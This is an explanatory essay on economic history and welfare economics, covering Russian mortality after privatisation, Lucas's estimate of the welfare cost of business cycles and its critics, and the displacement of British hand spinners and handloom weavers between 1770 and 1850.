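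Estimates of total excess deaths depend on the number of deaths assumed to be normal. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites 7 million extra premature deaths in the former Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, including 4 million in Russia. The Russian figure looks high for so short a period. Registered deaths there rose from about 1.7 million in 1990 to 2.3 million in 1994. If the 1990 number is taken as normal, the excess up to 1995 comes to a little under 2 million, which is still enormous for a country at peace.

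The starting year matters here, as it did for the United States. From 1985 to 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government ran a campaign against alcohol, and life expectancy rose by nearly three years. A count that begins in 1989 starts soon after this unusual gain, some of which might have disappeared even without an economic collapse. Some of the men who died in the early 1990s may also have been heavy drinkers whose deaths the campaign had only postponed. The low American starting point and the high Russian one exaggerate the contrast between the countries, although it would be large from any reasonable baseline.

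### Alcohol, stress and the speed of privatisation

Brainerd and Cutler tested six explanations for the rise in deaths, using data on 23 formerly communist countries and a survey that followed Russian households. They ruled out a breakdown in emergency medicine as a main cause. In the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, for example, more people had strokes, but the share of them who died did not change. Smoking and obesity had barely increased. Fruit and vegetable consumption fell too little over the decade to explain more than about 3 percent of the rise. In the household survey, poverty did not predict who died, and the share of Russians who were underweight stayed the same.

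The remaining explanations were alcohol and stress. Alcohol became 58 percent cheaper relative to other goods between the end of 1990 and the end of 1994, and consumption rose 25 to 30 percent between 1992 and 1994. Brainerd and Cutler attributed about a quarter of the extra deaths to alcohol, with similar estimates from both sets of data. But alcohol can't be the whole explanation, because deaths also rose among women, who drank much less, and in mainly Muslim Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan.

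Brainerd and Cutler attributed another quarter of the increase in deaths to stress, which is harder to measure. One of their indicators was the minimum wage, which also set the level of many benefits. It fell from about a third of the average Russian wage in the late 1980s to less than 6 percent by 2000. Across countries, deaths rose more where the minimum wage fell further behind the average wage, even though poverty itself did not predict deaths among Russian households. Brainerd and Cutler took this to mean that the fear of falling very far did more harm than being poor. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The cross-country comparison covers only 18 countries, and the result is barely significant. Stress can also lead people to drink, so the shares attributed to stress and alcohol may overlap. About half the increase remained unexplained.

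Another explanation is the speed at which governments sold off state enterprises. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee reported in *The Lancet* that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in death rates among working-age men, and suggested that unemployment was the main link. Critics, including Christopher Gerry and colleagues in the same journal, questioned the result. Azarova and colleagues describe one objection that countries which privatised quickly may have differed in other ways that affected health, and another that a pattern across countries need not hold for individuals, since the men who died may not have been those affected by privatisation.

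Azarova and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the *Lancet* study, tried to answer both objections by comparing towns within Russia. According to *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (2024), Soviet planners had built more than a thousand new towns, many of them around one enterprise that also provided housing and health care. The researchers chose ten such towns where at least 90 percent of the main enterprise's shares had been privatized within two years. They matched these with ten where less than half had been, using population, earlier death rates, pollution, health care and other factors. There were no usable death records for individuals, so interviewers asked 13,932 residents in 2014 and 2015 about their parents, siblings and male partners.

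Among the 12,086 men in the analysis, 10.6 percent of those in the fast towns and 9.3 percent of those in the slow towns died between 1992 and 1998. Adjusted for age, education and occupation, the death rate was 17 percent higher in the fast towns (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 31 percent). Other versions of the analysis gave differences of 13 to 21 percent. The estimates for women were similar in size but mostly not statistically significant.

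Two checks support a causal reading. Death rates did not differ between the two groups of towns before privatisation, from 1985 to 1991, or among relatives who had spent most of the 1990s elsewhere. But people were recalling events from 20 to 25 years earlier, and the study missed anyone who had moved away and covered only 20 towns. Azarova and colleagues also had no local alcohol prices, so they could not test political scientist Daniel Treisman's rival view that cheap vodka was the primary cause. Even if their estimate is right, a gap of 13 to 21 percent is small next to a 74 percent rise in deaths among men aged 35 to 44. Fast privatisation probably made the crisis worse, but most of the increase must have had other causes.

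### What separates a survivable slump from a lethal one

Across the formerly communist countries, death rates tended to rise more between 1989 and 1994 where output per head fell more, with a correlation of −0.60 between the two changes. In the United States between the wars, by contrast, growth went with worse health. The formerly communist countries' correlation weakened to −0.13 for 1994 to 2000. Even between 1989 and 1994, Russia had many more deaths than its fall in output would predict, and the excess is larger still if, as some economists argue, official statistics exaggerated that fall.

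Poland and Hungary are useful for comparison because they went through the same change of economic system, with large falls in income, and avoided a lasting rise in deaths:

| | United States, 1929–33 | Russia, 1989–94 | Poland and Hungary, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Fell by almost a third | Fell by over a third | Fell sharply at first |
| Life expectancy during the slump | Rose | Fell steeply | Little or no lasting fall |
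| Life expectancy in earlier decades | Rising | Mostly stagnant | Mostly stagnant |
| Protection for the poorest | Very little | Minimum wage collapsed | Minimum wage held up |
| Alcohol | Illegal to sell | Much cheaper | Consumption flat or falling |

The long-term trend in health may explain why American deaths fell, since medicine and public health were making rapid progress against infections. But it can't explain why Russia did so much worse than Poland, where life expectancy had also stagnated. Differences in the safety net could explain the contrast between Russia and Poland, but not the fall in American deaths, because the United States had hardly any safety net. Whether people lose security they had relied on may matter more. Russians had lived with guaranteed jobs and pensions, and many lost housing and health care along with their employer's support.

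Alcohol is the only condition in the table that fits all three cases. Prohibition, which banned the sale of alcohol in the United States, lasted until December 1933. But people drank illegally, and nobody has shown that Prohibition kept American deaths down during the slump. In Russia, where the evidence is much better, alcohol explains perhaps a quarter of the increase in deaths. Three cases that differ in so many ways can't establish the cause, and the comparisons among formerly communist countries and among Russian towns deserve more weight than the one between Russia and the United States.

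According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's release on the American study of bank closures, whether health improves or worsens in hard times depends mainly on how governments respond. That explanation doesn't fit the timing of events in the early 1930s well. Americans had already gained six years of life expectancy by 1933, when federal emergency jobs employed fewer than half a million people on average. New Deal spending may have helped later, and Duque and Schmitz found signs that it softened the harm to children born in those years, though their estimates were imprecise. The explanation fits Russia better, where the government let the minimum wage collapse and vodka become cheap while middle-aged men were dying at rates one would not have predicted from the output figures alone.

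## How averaging over people makes concentrated losses look small

Economists who estimate the cost of slumps have often used only national aggregates, and many of their estimates are tiny. In 1987 Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated that Americans would give up less than a hundredth of one percent of their consumption to be rid of booms and recessions. He repeated the exercise in *Macroeconomic Priorities* (2003) and got about a twentieth of one percent, or $20 a year for someone who spends $40,000. He concluded that long-run growth matters far more.

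His arithmetic is correct. His critics mostly object to the consumer he used, who is an average of everyone.

### Lucas's calculation

Lucas imagined one consumer who stands for the whole country and spends, in year t,

cₜ = Cₜ · e^(−σ²/2) · εₜ.

Here Cₜ is trend consumption and εₜ is a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The middle term keeps average consumption on the trend, so good years offset bad ones in the average.

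The consumer's wellbeing, or utility, in a year is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln c if γ = 1, where c is consumption that year and γ measures risk aversion. When consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes 2^γ times as valuable, which is twice as valuable if γ = 1 and eight times as valuable if γ = 3.

Lucas then asked by what fraction λ consumption would have to rise in every year to make up for the fluctuations. The answer solves

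(1 + λ)^(1−γ) · E[cₜ^(1−γ)] = Cₜ^(1−γ),

where E means the average over all possible outcomes. For a bell curve, the average of ε^(1−γ) is e^((1−γ)²σ²/2). Substituting this, taking logs and dividing by 1 − γ gives

ln(1 + λ) = σ²/2 − (1 − γ)σ²/2 = ½γσ².

When λ is small, ln(1 + λ) is almost equal to λ, so the cost is about ½γσ². American consumption per head from 1947 to 2001 varied around a straight-line trend with σ = 0.032. With γ = 1, the cost is ½ × 0.032² = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent. With γ = 4, the top of the range that Lucas thought economists use, it is 0.2 percent.

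Smoothing also affects this result. If the trend curves to follow the data, σ falls to 0.022 and the estimated cost falls by more than half, to 0.024 percent, although nobody's consumption has changed.

Much of the early criticism was about γ. Lucas inferred a low value from interest rates. People who expect to be richer later need a reward for saving, and in his model the return on capital equals their impatience plus γ times the growth rate. If capital returns 5 percent and consumption per head grows by 2 percent, γ can't exceed 2.5. But shares have returned about 6 percentage points more than bonds, and explaining this gap by risk aversion alone requires a γ of perhaps 50 or 100. One study that used such a value put the cost of fluctuations at 10 percent of consumption. Lucas replied that nobody has found such high risk aversion in the insurance people buy, or in the extra pay they demand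 for jobs with risky earnings.

Another study avoided choosing a value for γ by estimating the price of risk from financial markets. It found that removing only cycles of eight years or less would be worth about 0.3 percent. Lucas thought better monetary and fiscal policy could remove at most 30 percent of the variation, so he cut this estimate to 0.1 percent and treated it as a ceiling.

Growth comes out very differently. Suppose γ = 1 and the consumer gives each year 95 percent of the weight of the year before. If growth is permanently higher by g, log consumption in year t rises by gt, and adding up the weighted yearly gains gives

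ln(1 + λ) = g × 0.95/0.05 = 19g.

One extra percentage point of growth is therefore worth about 21 percent of consumption, roughly 400 times as much as ending the fluctuations. Lucas made the same comparison with actual policies. He estimated, for instance, that ending taxes on income from capital would eventually raise American consumption by 7.5 to 15 percent. But getting there would require years of high investment and low consumption, and after subtracting the consumption lost in those years, he put the gain at 2 to 4 percent. So even by a growth economist's estimates, the consumption lost during a transition can cancel most of the eventual gain.

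### The same fall, shared differently

Suppose average consumption falls by 5 percent. The equivalent loss is the percentage cut that, if applied to everyone, would be as bad as the actual losses. If everyone loses 5 percent, the equivalent loss is therefore 5 percent. If instead a tenth of the people lose half their consumption and the others lose nothing, the average still falls by 0.1 × 50 = 5 percent, and a chart of consumption per head would look the same.

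To find the equivalent loss x, set everyone's consumption to 1 before the fall. Average utility after an equal cut must match average utility after the unequal one. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1),

ln(1 − x) = 0.9 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.0693.

Raising e to both sides gives 1 − x = 0.933, so x is about 6.7 percent. With γ = 3, utility is −½c⁻², and the factor −½ cancels:

(1 − x)⁻² = 0.9 × 1⁻² + 0.1 × 0.5⁻² = 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

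Then 1 − x = 1/√1.3 = 0.877, and x is about 12.3 percent.

The fall in the average understates the harm by about a quarter with γ = 1 and by well over half with γ = 3. The gap grows quickly as losses become more extreme. If 5.6 percent of people lose nine-tenths of their consumption, the average again falls by 5 percent, but the equivalent loss now depends heavily on γ, rising from 12 percent with γ = 1 to 61 percent with γ = 3.

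The meaning of γ depends on who is judging. For someone who doesn't yet know whether they will be among the unlucky tenth, it describes their attitude to risk, which insurance or share prices may help estimate. For an observer who already knows who lost, it describes how much more a poor person's dollar should count than a rich person's, and market prices can't settle that. *Are the Costs of the Business Cycle "Trivially Small"?*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, disputes Lucas's treatment of risk using Amartya Sen's idea that people may care who makes a choice. A weaver whose trade collapses usually hasn't chosen that risk, unlike a worker who buys risky shares.

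Lucas's formula contains a similar effect, because σ is squared. If a tenth of the population bears all of a fluctuation, their consumption swings ten times as much as the average does. The cost to each of them is a hundred times Lucas's figure, or about 5 percent. Averaged over everyone, it is ten times his figure, or 0.5 percent. In *The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization*, a survey of the replies to Lucas, Barlevy (2005) says one reason to distrust aggregate data is that a small fall in total consumption may consist of very large falls for a few people, whom nobody can identify in advance.

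### Workers without insurance

Concentrated losses do less damage if people can borrow, save or insure themselves. This is why the first economists to replace Lucas's single consumer with many uninsured workers still found small losses from business cycles. According to Barlevy's survey, Ayşe İmrohoroğlu estimated in 1989 that ending business cycles would be worth 0.3 percent of consumption to workers who couldn't borrow, and only 0.05 percent to those who could borrow at 8 percent interest. American workers usually found new jobs fairly soon, so modest savings were enough to get them through unemployment.

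Andrew Atkeson and Christopher Phelan got just 0.02 percent in 1994 because they assumed that ending the cycle would leave each worker's average risk of unemployment unchanged. Suppose a worker has a 3 percent chance of being unemployed in a boom and a 9 percent chance in a recession. If the government held the chance at 6 percent every year, fewer people would be out of work at once than in a recession, but just as many would be out of work over the years.

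Per Krusell and Anthony Smith assumed that ending the business cycle would also reduce each worker's own risk. In their model, which Smith (2003) describes in *Tony Smith on Business Cycles and Inequality*, households can save but can't buy insurance against losing a job, and some are less patient than others, so the model reproduces the very unequal American distribution of wealth. To remove the cycle, Krusell and Smith held each worker's luck fixed and averaged over good and bad times. Someone lucky enough to keep a job even in a recession is unaffected, while someone who would lose it only in a recession gets an income between what they would have with the job and without it.

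The average gain from eliminating business cycles was 0.1 percent of consumption. The poorest unemployed people gained about 4 percent and the richest households 2 percent, while most people in the middle lost slightly. With less risk to guard against, households save less, so there is less capital. This raises interest rates, which helps the rich, and lowers wages, which hurts the middle. Barlevy lists an average of −0.66 percent for the same model, meaning people would be better off on average with the cycles. He was probably using another of Krusell and Smith's experiments, which Lucas describes as leaving out part of the cost of building up capital.

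*Revisiting the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell, Mukoyama and colleagues, 2009) later added long-term unemployment, with low benefits and job prospects that get much worse in recessions. The average gain from ending cycles rose to as much as 1 percent, but the gain was around 30 percent for very poor people who had been out of work for a long time.

Storesletten, Telmer and Yaron (2000), in *The Welfare Cost of Business Cycles Revisited*, gave workers finite lives and let the risks to individual earnings rise in recessions. They estimated costs about ten times as large as Lucas's. Barlevy reports their estimates as 0.6 percent on average and 1.5 percent for households without savings, rising to 2.5 and 7.4 percent with greater risk aversion. Lucas objected that the young workers who suffer most in this model would in reality get help from their families. He argued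 that the costs with γ = 1, averaged over all ages, are no larger than Krusell and Smith's. Assuming family help is reasonable for a student with prosperous parents, but not for a family whose members all worked in the same declining trade.

### Losses that last

Savings can cover six months without pay, but not the loss of a quarter of a salary for thirty years. Krebs (2005) models such permanent losses in *Job Displacement Risk and the Cost of Business Cycles*. In the model, 4 percent of workers lose their jobs each year, in both expansions and recessions. Long-serving workers who lose a job in an expansion earn 17 percent less from then on, and those who lose one in a recession earn 33 percent less. Krebs based these figures on measured losses, but the evidence on how losses vary with the economy came mainly from comparing local labour markets and industries, and he called the inference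 tentative.

In the version without cycles, every displaced long-serving worker loses 25 percent, the average of the two. That change alone is worth 0.57 percent of lifetime consumption to long-serving workers and 0.30 percent to others. With γ = 2, it is worth 1.37 percent to long-serving workers. In the published version, Krebs (2007) again found sizable costs and showed that they can be large even if the variance of individual incomes never changes.

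Total income in Krebs's model grows by exactly 2 percent every year, because small gains for those who keep their jobs offset the losses of those who don't. A chart of output per head would therefore be perfectly smooth, and a calculation that treats everyone as a single consumer would put the welfare loss from business cycles at zero.

Krebs measured only the extra harm of losing a job at a bad time. Workers in his model can still lose their jobs after the business cycle is removed, and that remaining risk matters more for a technological transition, which can destroy jobs in a boom as well as in a recession. If a random 4 percent of workers each year permanently lose 25 percent of their earnings and the others gain just enough to keep the total unchanged, his formula puts the cost of the risk at about 4 percent of lifetime consumption, roughly seven times the cost of the cycle. That estimate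 is probably too high for most workers, because someone who has just lost a long-held job has less to lose the next time.

| Study | Why losses are uneven | Average cost | Cost to the hardest-hit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | One consumer, so they are not | 0.05% | None separate |
| Smith | Unemployment, little wealth | 0.1% | About 4% |
| Krusell and colleagues | Long-term unemployment | Up to 1% | About 30% |
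| Storesletten and colleagues | Individual risks rise in recessions | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Krebs | Permanent losses of earnings | 0.3–0.6% | 0.57%, before anyone knows who will lose a job |

Robert Barro, who helped collect the disaster data described earlier, raised the estimated cost much further while still assuming a single consumer. In 2009 he estimated that society would give up about 20 percent of output every year to eliminate the risk of rare disasters, and about 1.5 percent to eliminate ordinary fluctuations. The first figure is high because disasters are deep and, in his model, permanent. A 2 percent yearly chance of permanently losing 22 percent of output lowers average growth by about half a percentage point. By the growth formula above, that is worth 10 percent of consumption even with γ = 1. Barro's result is a reason to worry about collapses, but a model with a single consumer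 cannot show whether averages hide unequal losses.

Lucas accepted that economic fluctuations as large as those before the Second World War, with little social insurance, had been very harmful. He also warned that his low estimates depend on unemployment insurance at post-war American levels. They are therefore a poor guide to nineteenth-century Britain, or to any transition in which many workers have no such insurance.

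Part of the gap between Lucas and his critics comes from his assumption that booms make up for recessions, which is separate from the question of inequality. Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that recessions are shortfalls below what the economy could produce, with no matching surplus in good years. Barlevy calculates that, on their view, ending recessions would be worth 1.6 to 1.9 percent of consumption. Adding possible effects on growth, he puts the total cost at over 10 percent, but he stresses that governments may be unable to prevent many of the shocks responsible.

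### Could the winners pay the losers?

In a transition, some people gain while others lose. Economists often judge such changes by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. His example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Consumers gained more than landlords lost, and Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether to compensate the landlords.

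Lucas's method for a group of people has the same structure. He expresses each person's gain or loss as an amount of compensation and adds up the amounts.

Suppose everyone consumes the same amount until a new technology raises consumption by 8 percent for nine people in ten and halves it for the rest. Average consumption rises by 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2 percent, so the growth curve goes up. The change also passes the compensation test, because if each winner handed over 5.6 percent of their original consumption, the losers would be back where they started and the winners would still be 2.4 percent ahead.

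If the winners don't compensate the losers, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly under logarithmic utility (0.9 × ln 1.08 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0), so a change that adds 2.2 percent to output leaves average utility almost unchanged. With γ = 3, the change is as bad as a 7.6 percent cut for everyone. The Kaldor-Hicks test is a sound way to check whether the winners could afford to compensate the losers, but using it to call a change good when no compensation follows assumes that a dollar counts the same whoever has it. The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941: a change can shift prices so much that both the change and its reversal pass.

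A stronger argument from the test's supporters is that if a society adopts thousands of changes that pass it, and different people lose each time, nearly everyone may eventually come out ahead without compensation. The argument holds when losses are small and scattered. It fails if the same people keep losing, or if one loss is so large that the person never recovers.

Compensation also fails if the losers die first. A long growth curve combines a weaver's lost wages in the 1830s with the higher incomes of people born a century later, who can't pay him anything. A government can compensate him while he is alive by borrowing the money and leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt. Britain raised £20 million this way when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, but it paid the slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing.

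Many of the models above rule out the problem by assumption. Krusell and Smith's households are dynasties that live for ever, so a grandfather's loss and his granddaughter's gain belong to the same consumer. Whether a change counts as a gain or a loss then depends on how much weight the future gets. One example is a dynasty that consumes 20 percent less than it otherwise would for 30 years, and 20 percent more for ever after. With γ = 1, this is as bad as a permanent cut of about 13 percent if each year counts 95 percent as much as the one before, but as good as a permanent rise of 8 percent if each year counts 99 percent as much. Under either weighting, people who live and die within the first 30 years get only the loss.

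### What slower growth costs

People who would have been better off under faster growth are even harder to see than displaced workers. Suppose a country protects every threatened trade, and its output per head grows by 1.5 percent a year when it could have grown by 2. After 50 years, output per head has more than doubled and the curve has no dip, but people are 22 percent poorer than they could have been. A displaced weaver can petition Parliament, but someone who never got a better job because the firm that would have offered it never opened doesn't know that anything is missing.

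Some of the losses are deaths. The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that people in richer countries live longer, and that extra income is associated with the largest gains in life expectancy in the poorest countries. Where a town can't yet afford clean water, a ten-year delay in growth may kill many children, and no statistical office will record slow growth as the cause. Preston attributed most of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to causes other than income, such as better medicine and public health, but even the 10 to 25 percent he credited to rising incomes represents a great many lives.

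Under the same formulas, with γ = 1 and Lucas's weights, permanently losing half a percentage point of growth is as bad as immediately and permanently cutting everyone's consumption by about 9 percent. That is worse than a tenth of people permanently losing half their consumption, which is equivalent to a 6.7 percent cut for everyone. With γ = 3, the concentrated loss is worse, equivalent to a 12.3 percent cut, compared with about 5 percent for the slower growth. A high γ gives more weight to people who have become poor and less to future people who will be richer anyway. Someone who cares a great deal about the displaced should therefore care somewhat less about growth, at least in a country that is already rich.

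A government can usually allow a technology and still help the people it displaces. Smith suggests that taxing the rich to insure the poor, with a small subsidy for the middle, might leave everyone better off. Barlevy makes a related point about an argument that growth requires experiments, some of which fail badly. Banning the experiments could cause stagnation, but softening the consequences of failure would not necessarily do so.

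Insurance also has a cost, which Lucas thought was high. He cited Edward Prescott's estimate that French households would gain the equivalent of 20 percent of their consumption from American tax rates, largely because they would work more. The estimate is for a representative household, so it doesn't measure the effect on people who depend on the transfers that French taxes pay for. Still, the cost of raising the money limits how much compensation is possible. In the example of the new technology, full compensation leaves a surplus of only 2.2 percent of the original output. If the taxes needed to fund that compensation reduced output by more than the surplus, the winners could make up only part of the losers' loss.

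## Displaced trades inside a growing economy: British textile workers, 1770 to 1850

Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, spun yarn by hand. Nearly all of them were women, and the rest were children. By the 1830s factory machines had replaced hand spinning. Over the same decades, output per worker across the economy rose by about a quarter, and the average wage, adjusted for prices, rose by about 14 percent. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimated the number of spinners for a 2026 article in *Past & Present*, which he summarises in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. He calls the end of hand spinning the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined.

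### How hand spinning disappeared

Hand spinning was probably the biggest source of work outside farming. A dealer supplied cotton, wool or flax, and a woman spun it into yarn on a wheel at home, often with her children's help, and was paid by the piece. She could leave the wheel during the harvest and return to it in winter, when there was little farm work. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, found spinners all over the country, including in families whose men had nothing to do with textiles. They calculated that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 spinners in 1750 if all had worked full time. Many worked part time, so the number of people who earned something from spinning must have been higher.

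Historians disagree about how much hand spinners earned. The economic historian Robert Allen argued that their rising pay explains why Britain was the first to invent machines to replace them. Humphries and Schneider challenged this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), estimating that spinners produced and earned less than Allen had claimed. But even a low wage mattered in farming counties where men earned little.

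In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that it took 2,000 hours after the invention of a machine called the mule around 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. Wool and flax were harder to mechanise, so hand spinners of those fibres kept their work longer. Workers smashed some of the early spinning machines in the 1770s. A booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced labour, and in the same year Parliament investigated the distress they had caused in Lancashire, but the government did nothing.

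Factories hired spinners, and in the 1790s they paid perhaps twice the long-run average for hand spinning. But they offered far fewer jobs than hand spinning had, and most were not where hand spinners lived. The first mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote areas, and had plenty of work for children but little for men, so a farm labourer's family in Suffolk could not easily move to one. Many mill owners made up for the shortage of workers with orphans sent by parish authorities.

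According to Schneider, the factory jobs that the new technology directly created employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and men and boys held more than half of them. He concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed other work. This compares population shares eighty years apart, so it measures the decline in women's work better than the number of women who lost their livelihoods. Some spinners grew old and died while the trade was shrinking, and their daughters never took it up.

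### What the parishes reported

Nobody collected national unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider went through more than 200 written sources that mention what work women could find. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of his study, draws on more than 2,200 observations.

The best evidence on women's work comes from three surveys. Arthur Young, who wrote about farming, toured England around 1770 and reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Women could find work almost everywhere. Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797 covered fewer places, and only a handful had little or only seasonal work. Shortages were much more common in the replies from 1,563 parishes that a royal commission on poor relief published in 1834. Of these parishes, 34 percent reported little or irregular work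 for women and 14 percent reported none. Nineteen percent said that women's work was seasonal, including some of those that reported little or irregular work.

Young and the commission did not cover all the same places, which could by itself make their results differ, so Schneider compared the locations that appear in both surveys. Around 1770 all of these places had some work for women, only one had little or irregular work, and more than 40 percent had spinning. In the 1830s none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work, and in more than 20 percent the work was seasonal.

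The matching is strong evidence that women's work had become scarcer. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because demand for labour on arable farms was falling too, but several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, which connects the decline to that trade. The percentages count parishes regardless of size, so they cannot be converted into an unemployment rate. Some parishes may also have exaggerated their hardship because the commission was investigating poverty. Schneider accepts that an exact count of unemployed women is impossible and that some former spinners surely found other work.

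J. L. and Barbara Hammond, historians who wrote about cotton workers in 1919, were more optimistic. They pointed out that attacks on spinning machines stopped after 1779, and thought this was because growing trade had soon absorbed anyone who lost work. Both accounts may be right about different places. In the cotton districts, cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, and many former spinners became weavers, but a woman who had spun wool in a village in the south or east had no such boom nearby.

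Much of the loss was also hidden inside families. A wife who lost her spinning work became dependent on her husband, at a time when few labourers earned enough to support a household alone. Humphries and Schneider report that contemporaries widely blamed the loss of spinning for the soaring cost of poor relief. According to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, the effect of losing this work probably varied a great deal between families, depending on who was in the household and what other work was available locally.

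Schneider blames the long neglect of the spinners partly on the way women worked. They combined several kinds of work, which left fewer records than a man's single occupation, and historians tended to underestimate it. Some scholars also assumed that women had given up paid work because they preferred housework or leisure. Economic historians had no statistics to start from and did not try to build a measure from descriptions. Without numbers, the loss looked small, so few people tried to measure it.

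This may have affected economic theory too. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest he was thinking of the cotton spinners, whose experience looked fairly painless from a distance. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind considerably. Nobody has found a particular event that persuaded him, but by then another group of textile workers was protesting loudly.

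### How the handloom weavers rose and fell

Spinning machines produced more yarn than the existing weavers could use, so weavers' pay rose sharply. A handloom weaver earned about 75 pence a week in 1770 and about 276 pence in 1805, but by 1830 the wage was back to 75 pence. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) takes these figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, from a statistician's work of 1910. A building craftsman's daily wage nearly doubled between the 1770s and the 1830s, so a weaver's pay in 1830 was much lower relative to a craftsman's than it had been in 1770.

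In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2016), Allen argues that weavers' high pay in the good years helped to cause the bad years that followed. A power loom saves labour, so it is worth more when labour costs more. High pay therefore made it profitable to develop and use power looms that would have been too inefficient to compete with cheaper workers. As the machines improved, they made the weavers' skills worthless.

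The figures on employment look surprisingly healthy for a long time:

| Year | Handloom cotton weavers | Cotton factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | 371,000 |

Between 1806 and 1820, handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 to 99 pence, but the trade would have looked like it was thriving to anyone counting jobs, because the number of weavers rose by 56,000. Total employment in the industry was also almost the same in 1850 as in 1820, although the number of handloom weavers had fallen by five-sixths.

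Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in pay mainly to the power loom, which explains the decline after 1820 much better than the decline before it. In 1820 there were about 14,000 power looms and 11,000 factory weavers, against 240,000 handloom weavers, and the early power looms had hardly been faster than handlooms. Before then, overcrowding probably lowered pay more than the power loom did. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people kept entering the trade, including women who had lost their spinning work. By the mid-1820s the power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

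Evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835 shows how the fall affected households. Around 1800 a weaver's weekly income could buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat. The committee averaged these four amounts to get 281 pounds of food, and found that the average had fallen to 103 by 1818–25. Potatoes dominate this measure, but price indexes show much the same decline. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. After paying for the looms and similar costs, the family in 1833 had less than 8 shillings left for food, clothes and everything else.

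These figures have weaknesses. Weavers earned by the piece, and their output varied widely. Many worked much longer hours as rates fell, so pay per hour fell even more than pay per week. Those who petitioned Parliament for help had reason to exaggerate. But the Hammonds found similar reports from people with no sympathy for the weavers, and none of the historians Acemoglu and Johnson cite disputes that weavers' pay collapsed.

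Weavers had few factory jobs to move to in the early years. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and their owners mostly wanted women and children, who cost less than adult men. The historian David Landes attributed the weavers' reluctance to leave to stubbornness, because factory work paid better by 1820 but meant giving up control of one's own day. Given the shortage of jobs, stubbornness can't be the main reason they stayed in the early years. Weavers began to leave in large numbers only after factory work of all kinds expanded in the 1820s and 1830s.

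An average for the cotton industry alone would have shown the collapse. Combining factory workers and handloom weavers, Acemoglu and Johnson put average pay at 200 pence a week in 1806 and 108 in 1820. But that average could recover without anyone getting a rise. Suppose factory workers always earned 124 pence, as they did in 1820, and handloom weavers always earned 75. With the numbers of workers in the table, the average would have risen by 23 percent, from 96 pence in 1831 to 119 in 1850, only because most of the handloom weavers were no longer in it.

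The weavers' loss was tiny in the national accounts. If the 240,000 weavers of 1820 had earned as much as weavers did in 1806, they would have received about £7 million more a year. That is very roughly 2 percent of British output in 1830, or about eighteen months' growth at the rate of the time. Even this overstates the effect on the growth curve, because lower pay for weavers made cloth cheaper, so customers gained part of what the weavers lost and output itself did not fall.

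### Did average wages keep up with output?

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) argued that the national averages also show workers falling behind. In the figures it used, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

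Allen's explanation is that new technology needed a great deal of capital, including houses and streets for growing towns, and businesses could not easily use more workers instead. Capital was scarce, so profits rose. In his model, business owners save about a fifth of their profits and workers save nothing, so higher profits lead to more investment. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Allen concluded that wages could not have kept pace earlier, because industrialisation depended on savings from high profits. If he was right, the workers of the 1820s helped to fund growth that benefited their grandchildren.

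Writers on AI still use this history. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) mentions both the ruined weavers and Allen's finding that wages stagnated while output per worker rose. Crafts had already objected to this use of the Industrial Revolution, in 2020, because he thought the gap between output and wages had been much smaller.

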